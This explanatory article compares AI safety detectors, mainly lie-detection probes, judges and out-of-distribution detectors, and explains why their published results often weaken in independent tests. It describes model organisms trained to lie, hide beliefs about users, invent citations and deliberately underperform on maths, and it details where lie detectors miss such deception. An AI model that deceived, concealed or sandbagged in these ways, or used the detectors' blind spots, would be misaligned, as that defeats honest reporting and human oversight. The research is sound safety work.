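# Why safety detection methods that succeed in their original papers fail in independent comparison

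## What is a safety detection method, and what counts as its failing?

A safety detection method, or detector, scores each input to an AI system, or each output from one, for some property that matters for safety, and flags the cases whose score passes a threshold. A detector may look for whether a language model is lying, whether a user's request is harmful, whether an input is unlike the system's training data, or whether an explanation of a decision misdescribes how the system reached it. Developers and auditors use detectors because nobody can read every conversation or follow every calculation by hand.

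Most detectors first appear in a paper by their inventors, which usually reports good results. Researchers who later test several detectors side by side have often reported worse results. The inventors may have made their own datasets, compared their detector with weak alternatives or chosen a metric that favored it, perhaps under pressure to publish. Alternatively, the later tests may be flawed. Knowing the cause would also help identify which reporting rules would lower the false-discovery rate, the share of claimed successes that are not real.

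### Four methods and what they guard against

A chatbot told to lie may say that the Eiffel Tower is in London. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a lie detector for such answers, based on the idea that a model that has just lied will respond differently to later questions. After the suspect answer, they ask the model a fixed set of yes/no questions that aren't tailored to the lie, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" They ask each question separately, resetting the conversation each time to the point just after the suspect answer. They then code the replies as ones and zeros and use logistic regression, a standard formula for turning such inputs into a probability, to estimate the chance that the answer was a lie.

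Pacchiardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as a lie only if the same model answers correctly when asked in the ordinary way, because otherwise the error may be an honest mistake. They were concerned that scammers and propagandists could use models to lie on their behalf, and that a developer's own model might learn to lie during training without anyone intending it. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors, and the same detector could satisfy the weak hope but fall far short of the strong one. Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one of many tools in an audit, so a moderate signal is enough, even a signal of general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it supports claims such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain hidden goal.

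The Eiffel Tower detector is a black-box method, so it uses only the model's text. White-box methods also use the model's internals, mainly its activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on those activations. Some probes take their input from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, which researchers hope people can interpret.

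Probes can be used to detect lies, but companies also use them to detect harmful prompts. A request for help finding security holes in the user's own company network may differ by only a few words from the same request about a stranger's network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the prompt and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can step in before the model continues its answer. Probes add little cost because they use activations the model has already computed, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read every prompt could double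 the cost. Other probes keep a running score. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) plots one over 19 consecutive tokens of a harmful request. The score starts near zero, rises as the request unfolds and triggers an alert at the first token where it crosses the threshold.

Out-of-distribution detectors address a different hazard, which is that a system may fail silently, as when a medical model confidently classifies a case it should have passed to a doctor. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the data on which a model was trained or tuned, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A program that reads handwritten digits has to name a digit whatever picture it receives. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and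 Gimpel, 2016) reports that such a program, when given random noise, named a digit with an average confidence of 91%.

Their detector uses that same confidence, called the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any category. It flags an input when this probability is low. Genuine digits tend to get probabilities even higher than 91%, so the comparison can be informative even though the 91% is misleading on its own. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

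Explanations of a model's decisions need checking too. A lender in the United States that refuses someone a loan must state its principal reasons. If a machine-learning model drove the refusal, the lender may use another algorithm to extract those reasons from the model. That algorithm can get them wrong, for example by citing a low income when the model's output depended on something else. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. An unfaithful explanation can lead a clinician to trust a diagnosis on the wrong grounds, or a developer to repair the wrong fault.

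An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the model used. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to mark the parts of an image that contributed to a model's output. A heatmap for pneumonia is plausible if it highlights the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease, but it could still be wrong about which parts of the image the model used.

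A faithfulness metric is a score for how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and it works as a detector of bad explanations because a poor score marks an explanation as suspect. One common metric, comprehensiveness, applies to explanations that pick out some words of a text as the reason for a prediction:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Here x is the text, R the chosen words, and s the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a film review is hostile, and the explanation is the word "tedious". If the probability is still 88% after "tedious" is removed, comprehensiveness is 0.02 and the explanation looks bad. If it drops to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and the explanation looks good. A companion metric, sufficiency, measures how much the probability falls when only the chosen words are kept, so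 a small drop suggests a good explanation.

Faithfulness metrics are harder to test than most other detectors. A researcher who instructs a model to lie, or feeds noise to a digit reader, knows at least roughly what the detector should flag. Checking an explanation of a large neural network requires a trustworthy account of what the network did, and usually none exists.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a lie detector scores eight replies. The four lies get 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four honest replies get 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To use these scores, someone must choose a threshold and flag every reply above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest replies that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the TPR and the true negative rate, which is the share of honest replies that the detector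 does not flag.

| Threshold | Lies flagged | Honest replies flagged | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure here because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it rewards a detector for always guessing the more common class. If one reply in a hundred is a lie, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

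Each threshold gives a true positive rate and a false positive rate. Plotting the first against the second for all possible thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC is also the probability that a random positive case (here a lie) scores higher than a random negative one (an honest reply), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four lies and four honest replies make sixteen pairs. The lie scores higher in every pair except the one that compares the lie at 0.4 with the honest reply at 0.5, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94.

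Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which an AUROC of 0.9 or higher is excellent. This detector is excellent on that scale, yet with the threshold at 0.8 it misses three in four lies and has a balanced accuracy of only 0.625. AUROC measures how well the scores rank lies above honest replies, whereas balanced accuracy measures the decisions made at one threshold, and 0.8 is a bad threshold for these scores. So two teams could publish very different numbers for the same eight scores without either making a mistake.

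Users of a detector often set its threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. Alfano and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flags at most 5% of harmless conversations in data reserved for tuning, then measure how much of the harmful material it catches. With the eight replies, a user who tolerates no false alarms can set the threshold at exactly 0.5 and catch three out of four lies.

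None of these numbers means much without a baseline, the simpler or older method that a new method must beat to be worth using. Beating chance is not enough. For OOD detection, the usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability. For a new probe architecture, it might be a plain linear probe or a language model prompted to look for harmful requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested that their black-box detector could serve as a baseline for white-box ones.

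### What makes a comparison independent

An independent comparison tests several existing methods under one protocol and is run by people who did not invent them. Statisticians call this a neutral comparison study. The standard account, *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013), sets three conditions. The comparison must be the article's main point, which rules out papers whose primary goal is to introduce a new method. The researchers should be reasonably neutral, and someone who published a rival method six months earlier probably is not. They should also choose the methods, datasets and evaluation criteria rationally.

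Neutral comparisons are important even when no one cheats. Boulesteix and colleagues observe that researchers tend to accept disappointing results caused by a programming error in a competitor's method, but would look for the bug if the same error occurred in their own. This may help explain why none of the 43 new-method papers in their survey reported that the new method had lost.

They draw a parallel with medicine. Phase I and II trials check on small numbers of patients whether a drug is tolerable and shows signs of working. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment, and phase IV studies follow it in ordinary use. They complain that data analysis journals often treat the equivalent of phases III and IV as not worth publishing, although nobody would accept medical journals that printed only small early trials. *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics*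 (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2022) adapts the four phases to statistical methods. In phase I, researchers set out the method's logic and proofs, and in phase II they provide some evidence in a narrow setting. In phase III, they test the method across a wide range of settings, where possible with a neutral comparison to avoid "inventor bias". By the end of phase IV, users know when to prefer the method and when to avoid it.

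On this scheme, the typical original paper on a safety detector belongs to phase II. This is a normal stage for a new method, but readers go wrong when they treat phase II evidence as phase III evidence. The parallel with drug trials is limited, because regulators can stop a treatment between phases and no one does this for statistical methods.

Neutrality also comes in degrees. Cooney and colleagues test older lie detectors alongside a new probe of their own, so their study is independent only with respect to the older detectors. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest reading such a paper only for its comparison among the rival methods, while bearing in mind that those methods may have received less care than they would in a properly neutral study.

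### Four ways to fail

A safety detection method can fail in an independent comparison in at least four ways, which call for different verdicts on the method. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 critical surveys from across machine learning and sorted the criticisms into two groups. Internal validity concerns whether a result holds on its own benchmark, and external validity concerns whether it is informative about other problems. The four failures below divide roughly evenly between the two groups.

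Sometimes another team runs the same method on the same data and cannot reproduce the reported result. Small differences in code may be enough to cause this. Liao and colleagues report that BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, can shift by as much as 1.8 points depending on settings that papers often leave unstated, while the two best systems on one dataset were 0.14 points apart. Until someone finds the cause of the mismatch, the original result can't be used as evidence.

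A method can also fail when its reported result is reproduced but a simple baseline matches it. Suppose the lies in the lie detector's dataset happen to be shorter than the honest replies, and counting words gives the same AUROC of 0.94. The detector does separate lies from honest replies, but this result gives no reason to use it instead of a word count.

A detector may also beat every baseline on its original data and then fail on new data, because it is itself a trained model and can fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a direct test. The researchers train a probe on one type of lie, in which an instruction tells the model to deceive a user who asks whether a statement is true, and then score the probe on other types of lie that were absent from its training data. How much a failure matters depends on the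 use. A probe that detects only one sort of harmful request could still be useful to a company if that is the sort it receives.

Finally, a test may not measure what it is meant to measure. To test lie detectors, researchers often build a model organism, a model that they deliberately train to show a bad behaviour. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. It is lying only if it still believes otherwise. If training has changed its belief, or has only taught it to repeat the claim automatically, then the test wrongly labels its statements as lies and penalises a detector that correctly doesn't flag them. A high score on such a test would be as hard to interpret as a low one.

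## What happened when other teams tested lie detectors?

One of the first methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internals used no examples of lying. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that tracks what the model takes to be true. The researcher writes out each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", and records the activations for both versions. A linear probe turns each record into a probability that the answer is right. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. Training only adjusts it to make this quantity small on average:

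(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Here p₊ is the probe's probability for the "yes" version and p₋ its probability for the "no" version. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues prompted a model to answer wrongly, which raised hopes that it could detect when a model was giving an answer that it internally represents as false.

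Truth makes both terms small, but so do other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, objected that a probe can meet both conditions by tracking any property that a sentence has exactly when its negation lacks it, such as agreeing with popular opinion. They also trained probes that met the conditions closely but were bad at telling true statements from false ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, some probe makes the quantity exactly zero. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the probe often learned to detect which word was there instead of whether the review was favourable. A low value was therefore never good evidence that a probe had found the model's beliefs,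 and a larger dataset would not have helped.

### Detectors trained on lies

Other teams trained their detectors on labelled examples, which they got by instructing a model to lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their unrelated-questions classifier on only one kind of lie, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They reported that the classifier also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies that came up in settings such as a sales conversation. Cooney and colleagues note that its AUROC was lower, at 0.76, on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

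Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), at the safety lab Apollo Research, used activations instead in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Later papers call their detector the Apollo probe. To train it, they gave the model an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, followed by a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", presented as if the model had written it. They left out the activations for the last few words of each sentence so that the probe could not learn from whether the finished statement was true. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best told the two instructions apart. They hoped these weights would detect an intention to deceive that is also present when a model lies for reasons of its own. In use, the probe scores every token of a reply and averages the scores.

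Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in scenarios such as a trading agent that hides its insider dealing. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary ones, though an apparent error in the released code inflated part of that result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not think the probe was good enough to be a robust defence.

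A large outside test, *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues), followed in November 2025. It collected 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models and sorted them into seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of those datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. For Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe ranked most of these lies as less deceptive than the honest replies, which is worse than chance.

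Cooney and colleagues' own detector, the Did-You-Lie probe, follows a suspicious reply with the question "Did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no. To train the probe, the researchers asked models which country a famous city is in, under instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then keep lying. Because a lying model answers "yes" in some of these examples and "no" in others, the probe can't succeed by looking only at the answer word. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, and discarded cases where an honest model confessed to a lie it had not told. Earlier teams had also applied probes to follow-up questions, but they had trained those probes without follow-up questions.

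### Prompted lies and trained lies

In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues published a test of these three detectors alongside a chain-of-thought judge. The judge is another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript, including the chain of thought (the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer). The researchers first remove the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the tested model) because it might contain an order to lie. The judge then rates its confidence that the tested model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a flag.

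The researchers retrained the other three detectors for every model they tested, and set each threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. They used separate data to tune any settings a detector had, such as which layer to read. For the unrelated-questions classifier, they recorded how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on each of 50 questions, which carries more information than the answers alone. The two older detectors therefore don't seem to have been held back by poor setup.

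In the first test, the researchers told 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They used 64 system prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, such as pressure, a role to play or a plain order, and 64 that encouraged honesty. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged, which makes the lie harder to detect with follow-up questions. The researchers again kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, labels lies in a similar way for its own work on detectors.

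All four detectors did fairly well on these prompted lies, and they tended to do better on more capable models. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to 0.95 on several larger models. The judge reached 0.98 on some of the strongest models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Those two older models don't write out their reasoning before answering, so the judge saw only their replies. The unrelated-questions classifier needs immediate yes/no answers, so the researchers could not train it on models whose reasoning they could not switch off, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

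For the second test, the researchers trained models to lie. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected a base model's replies under that prompt, and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. They then fine-tuned the base model on those replies without the system prompt, so that the behaviour no longer depended on an instruction. They did this for seven hidden behaviours on each of two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Of the 14 resulting model organisms, 13 were usable and one did not lie consistently enough. The behaviours include fabricating academic citations about AI safety and underperforming on maths questions in English but not in other languages.

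In the Gender Secret organisms, the model holds a hidden belief about the user's gender. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, the version that believes the user is female uses the feminine form of the verb. When the user asks outright whether it believes they are male or female, it says it has no information about their gender. The detectors had to distinguish such denials from honest answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age.

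| Detector | Prompted trivia lies | Trained organisms | Gender Secret, prompted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86–0.90 |

The table shows balanced accuracies, and its middle two columns are medians. For the judge on trivia lies, the median is taken over its scores on the individual models. Every detector scored lower on the trained organisms, and the two older ones fell to chance or very near it, though their AUROCs fell less.

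Fine-tuning could have changed the models' internals so much that the old signals vanished, or the detectors may never have worked on this style of lie. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues gave the Gender Secret system prompts to an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B, which then kept the same secret without any fine-tuning (last column of the table). The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still at chance, so fine-tuning isn't needed to explain their failure. Both were trained on lies and statements about general facts, and what they learned did not carry over to a model denying what it knows about the user. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning is why it did poorly on the trained one.

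That re-run covers only one family of organisms and one base model, so the same split may not hold for invented citations or deliberate maths errors.

The starting medians are also uncertain. Cooney and colleagues describe them as scores on the same models, but their separate results for the two base models are 0.93 and 0.88 for the Did-You-Lie probe, and 0.76 and 0.80 for the unrelated-questions classifier. Measured from those scores, the probe lost more than the medians suggest and the classifier lost less. The two older detectors ended near chance whichever starting point is used. The judge's lead also calls for some caution, because the researchers had kept only transcripts in which the model's reasoning revealed its belief.

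### Targeted probes

Several specialised probes might catch lies that a single probe misses. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 Apollo-style probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the set of facts for only 2.5%. The researchers therefore had Claude write new instruction pairs, each aimed at one of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion or concealment.

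Averaged over ten test datasets, the original Apollo instructions gave an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement gave 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe separately for each dataset gave 0.797. That last figure is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing the results, and with 16 probes to try on a dataset, there is a good chance that at least one will beat the original by luck.

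They checked this in two ways. First, they split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Then they generated artificial examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. Some of the gain therefore looks real, provided the user knows in advance what kind of lie to expect.

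Cooney and colleagues tried the new training data in their own test of prompted trivia lies. With this data, the median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original Apollo probe. The new data improved accuracy on ten models and reduced it on nineteen. One of the nineteen was Gemma 2 9B, which Natarajan and colleagues had used for most of their work. Accuracy on that model fell from 0.77 to 0.73.

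This result is evidence against the new instructions as a general improvement, which was small even in the original paper. It is little evidence for or against matching a probe to a known threat, which Natarajan and colleagues recommend, because the institute trained one probe per model and used it on every kind of lie. Two of the original paper's five authors also work at the institute, so the test was not wholly independent.

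### Aletheia's Quest

A contest in July 2026, Aletheia's Quest, came closer to a neutral comparison, because its organisers were not entering a detector of their own. The organisers were Cadenza Labs, a research group whose members had helped to build Liars' Bench, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for running experiments on the internals of large models. In *Red Team*, a March 2026 call for proposals, Cadenza Labs asked which methods best detect lies and how much access to a model's internals helps, and offered to pay outside teams to build datasets of lies that would be hard for existing detectors to catch.

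Nine teams tested lie detectors in a contest, according to its public page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). As in Liars' Bench, the organisers judged what a model believed by what it said consistently when it was not under pressure to lie. The final ranking would depend on average AUROC over datasets the competitors had never seen.

EleutherAI, a research group that competed in the contest and led for most of the month, wrote a detailed account of it, though the group is likely to favor its own method. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. In the black-box track, a detector could read the transcript, ask the suspect model further questions and use a small trusted judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also access the suspect model's internals. Detectors had no internet access and at most 30 minutes for each set of 400 transcripts. The suspect models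 came from three families, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and included versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles, such as a Gemma version whose output included the claim that Somalia was a type of pasta.

While the contest ran, teams could check their progress on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. EleutherAI's account gives the scores of the organisers' baselines and its own final entries for each model family. Averaged over the three families, the balanced accuracies were:

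| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: language-model judge | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.681 |
| Baseline: unrelated questions | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.512 |
| Baseline: model judges itself | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Baseline: mean probe | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.538 |
| Baseline: follow-up probe | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.555 |
| Baseline: Did-You-Lie probe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.502 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.832 |
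| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.890 |

The Did-You-Lie probe had kept some signal on its inventors' trained organisms, but here it performed at chance, with an AUROC only slightly above chance. The follow-up probe scored 0.61 overall on Iris, with 0.82 on the Qwen models and about 0.50 on the other two families. On Notus, no baseline exceeded 0.57 for any family. EleutherAI considered Iris too easy to be informative because the organisers' simple judge already ranked its lies almost perfectly.

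EleutherAI's black-box entry used the same small judge in several steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, stripped of persona and hedging. Finally, it decided twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped the second time to cancel any preference for whichever option came first. The white-box entry added a step in which the suspect model read its own conversation as if someone else had written it and labeled the final reply as honest or not. The entry used an activation probe only for transcripts that involved tools and contained no claims the judge could check.

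In the first week, a rival scored 0.90 with a judge that later proved stronger than the rules allowed. EleutherAI then turned to judges too. On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on both leaderboards with a fine-tuned model and extensive prompting.

Such an entry may not detect lies. EleutherAI told its judge to call a reply deceptive if it contained even one confident, false claim. That rule would also flag honest mistakes, so it works best on data where they are rare. Many of the lies in the contest's development data were plain factual errors, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 2, which a competent fact-checker would catch without knowing what the suspect believed.

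EleutherAI had worse results with probes. It trained more than ten linear probes, mostly on data the organisers supplied, but promising probes repeatedly dropped towards chance on the leaderboard or inverted. After the contest it ran five of them on a larger collection of 28 datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but inverted on at least one. The probes had apparently found real signals, but the same signal could accompany lying in one setting and honesty in another.

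The account appeared before the organisers had announced the final placements. The final test used ten private datasets, and Al Zami and colleagues report that the winning white-box entry scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. The organisers' baseline, in which a model also judges itself, had scored exactly 0.500 on the validation sets, so how the model is asked may matter a great deal. EleutherAI found that showing Qwen 3.5 27B its own conversations as if they were another model's was highly effective, but the same method failed on Gemma and Nemotron.

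### When a lie and an honest reply use the same words

EleutherAI built a test in which a model's lies and true statements use the same words. It found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then attached the same apology for not knowing the answer to all 120, so the apology was a lie only for the first 60. Three judges that read only the transcripts reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, even though the identical apologies should have given them no way to tell which were lies.

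The explanation seems to be that language models learn from much the same text and so tend to know the same things. Whether the judge could answer the question on its own predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When EleutherAI compared only questions on which the judge's knowledge was the same, the remaining signal was indistinguishable from chance. Such a judge would be of little use against a model hiding something no other model knows.

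Probes can also succeed on denials for the wrong reason. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a model play honest and deceptive characters, then used the difference between its average activations in the two roles as a lie detector. On two small Llama models, this detector transferred to new datasets better than ordinary probes. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt it for Llama 3.3 70B and found that it inverted on the Liars' Bench dataset about hazardous knowledge, scoring honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

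They added characters who deny what they know, and the detector's score improved, but mainly because it now reacted to the wording of a denial. On that dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. When they compared only lies and honest replies that were word-for-word the same, the detector did no better on Llama than random directions. A second detector, built from the contrast between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, did separate these matching lies and honest replies on two models, and narrowly on a third. Their combination of the two approaches would have come 16th of 30 in the contest's final ranking.

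Lie detectors may do better with more training data and larger probes. At the safety organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources for *Telling FIBS* (2026). One of their probes is a small neural network that combines information from several layers and many tokens, whereas the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes each use a single layer. Most of the training lies contradict something stated earlier in the same transcript, which makes them easy to label.

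Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probe in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. In this setting, two model organisms both deny having a particular goal, but one is lying and the other is telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and the probe caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. This conflicts with the idea that activations hold no usable trace of a trained lie. However, the team ran the test themselves and set the thresholds on data similar to their training data. The Apollo probe's results looked just as good before other teams tested it.

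## Do out-of-distribution detectors beat the simplest baseline?

Researchers have mostly compared out-of-distribution detectors on image classifiers. The usual baseline is still Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability. Later detectors can clearly beat it when the unfamiliar images look very different from the training data. They improve on it little or not at all when the images show new kinds of object but otherwise look familiar. No other detector has consistently beaten the baseline at predicting which images the classifier will get wrong.

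### Three ways to score an image

An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of features, which are the activations of its last hidden layer. It then turns the features into one number for each category, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1, and the baseline takes the largest:

softmax score = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier knows only cats, dogs and trucks. A photo of a cat gets logits of 5, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. These add up to 158.5, so the score is 148.4/158.5, or 0.94. A photo of a plane gets logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give a score of 0.67, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag the plane but not the cat.

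Softmax throws away the overall size of the logits. Logits of 2, −1 and −2 also give 0.94, because subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps that information:

energy score = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This is 5.07 for the cat but 2.07 for an image with logits of 2, −1 and −2. A threshold of 3 would flag the second image, even though it has the same softmax probabilities as the cat.

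The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, ignores the logits and works on the features. Its user runs the training images through the network and computes the average feature vector μ_c for each category c. The user also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread around those averages and how they vary together. A new image with features h then gets this score:

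Mahalanobis score = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The score is low when the image is far from every category's average, relative to the normal spread. For example, if a single feature has an average of 10, a value of 16 has a squared distance of 9 when the standard deviation is 2, but only 1 when the standard deviation is 6.

Whether confidence or distance detects outliers better can depend on the dataset. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two small artificial datasets. In the first, the outliers lie far from both the training points and the boundary between the two classes. The classifier is therefore more confident about the outliers than about genuine data, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary, and a few stray training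 points lie near them. Here the softmax score has an AUROC of 1, while the distance score has an AUROC of 0.325, which is worse than chance.

### Tuning on one kind of outlier and testing on another

Many detectors have settings that the user must choose. For ODIN, an extension of the softmax baseline, these are the size of a small change made to the image and a constant that divides the logits before softmax is applied. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, point out that such settings in several earlier papers, including the ones that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, were chosen using test data. This isn't possible in actual use, because nobody knows beforehand what the outliers will look like.

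In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) chose each detector's settings and threshold with one outlier dataset, then measured its accuracy on a different one. They ran each detector on 308 combinations of three datasets, and on 46 ordinary tests that used the same outlier dataset for both steps. Half of the test images were outliers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

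A plain classifier trained to separate the familiar images from one outlier dataset was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third, because it had learned what distinguished the first two from each other. The other detectors also did worse in the three-dataset test, and those with the most flexibility to fit the outliers used for tuning tended to lose the most accuracy.

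However, the softmax baseline was not the most accurate detector. ODIN did best on the larger and more realistic images, although its average accuracy was below 80%. Even a detector that compared an image's raw pixels with those of the closest training image beat the softmax baseline on average. So Shafaei and colleagues showed that the published scores were too high, but they did not show that the newer methods had no advantage.

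Two years later, Tajwar and colleagues compared the softmax baseline with ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, without using any outliers for tuning. No method was best on every pair, but ODIN and Mahalanobis each had a higher AUROC than softmax on 14 of the 16.

That record depended on plentiful training data. When the researchers kept only 10% of the training images, Mahalanobis beat softmax on just 7 pairs, probably because estimating a covariance matrix takes many examples. ODIN still beat softmax on 13. The study introduced its own detector, so its comparison is independent only for the three older ones. The training images were low-resolution pictures of everyday objects or house numbers.

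### Forty methods and no single winner

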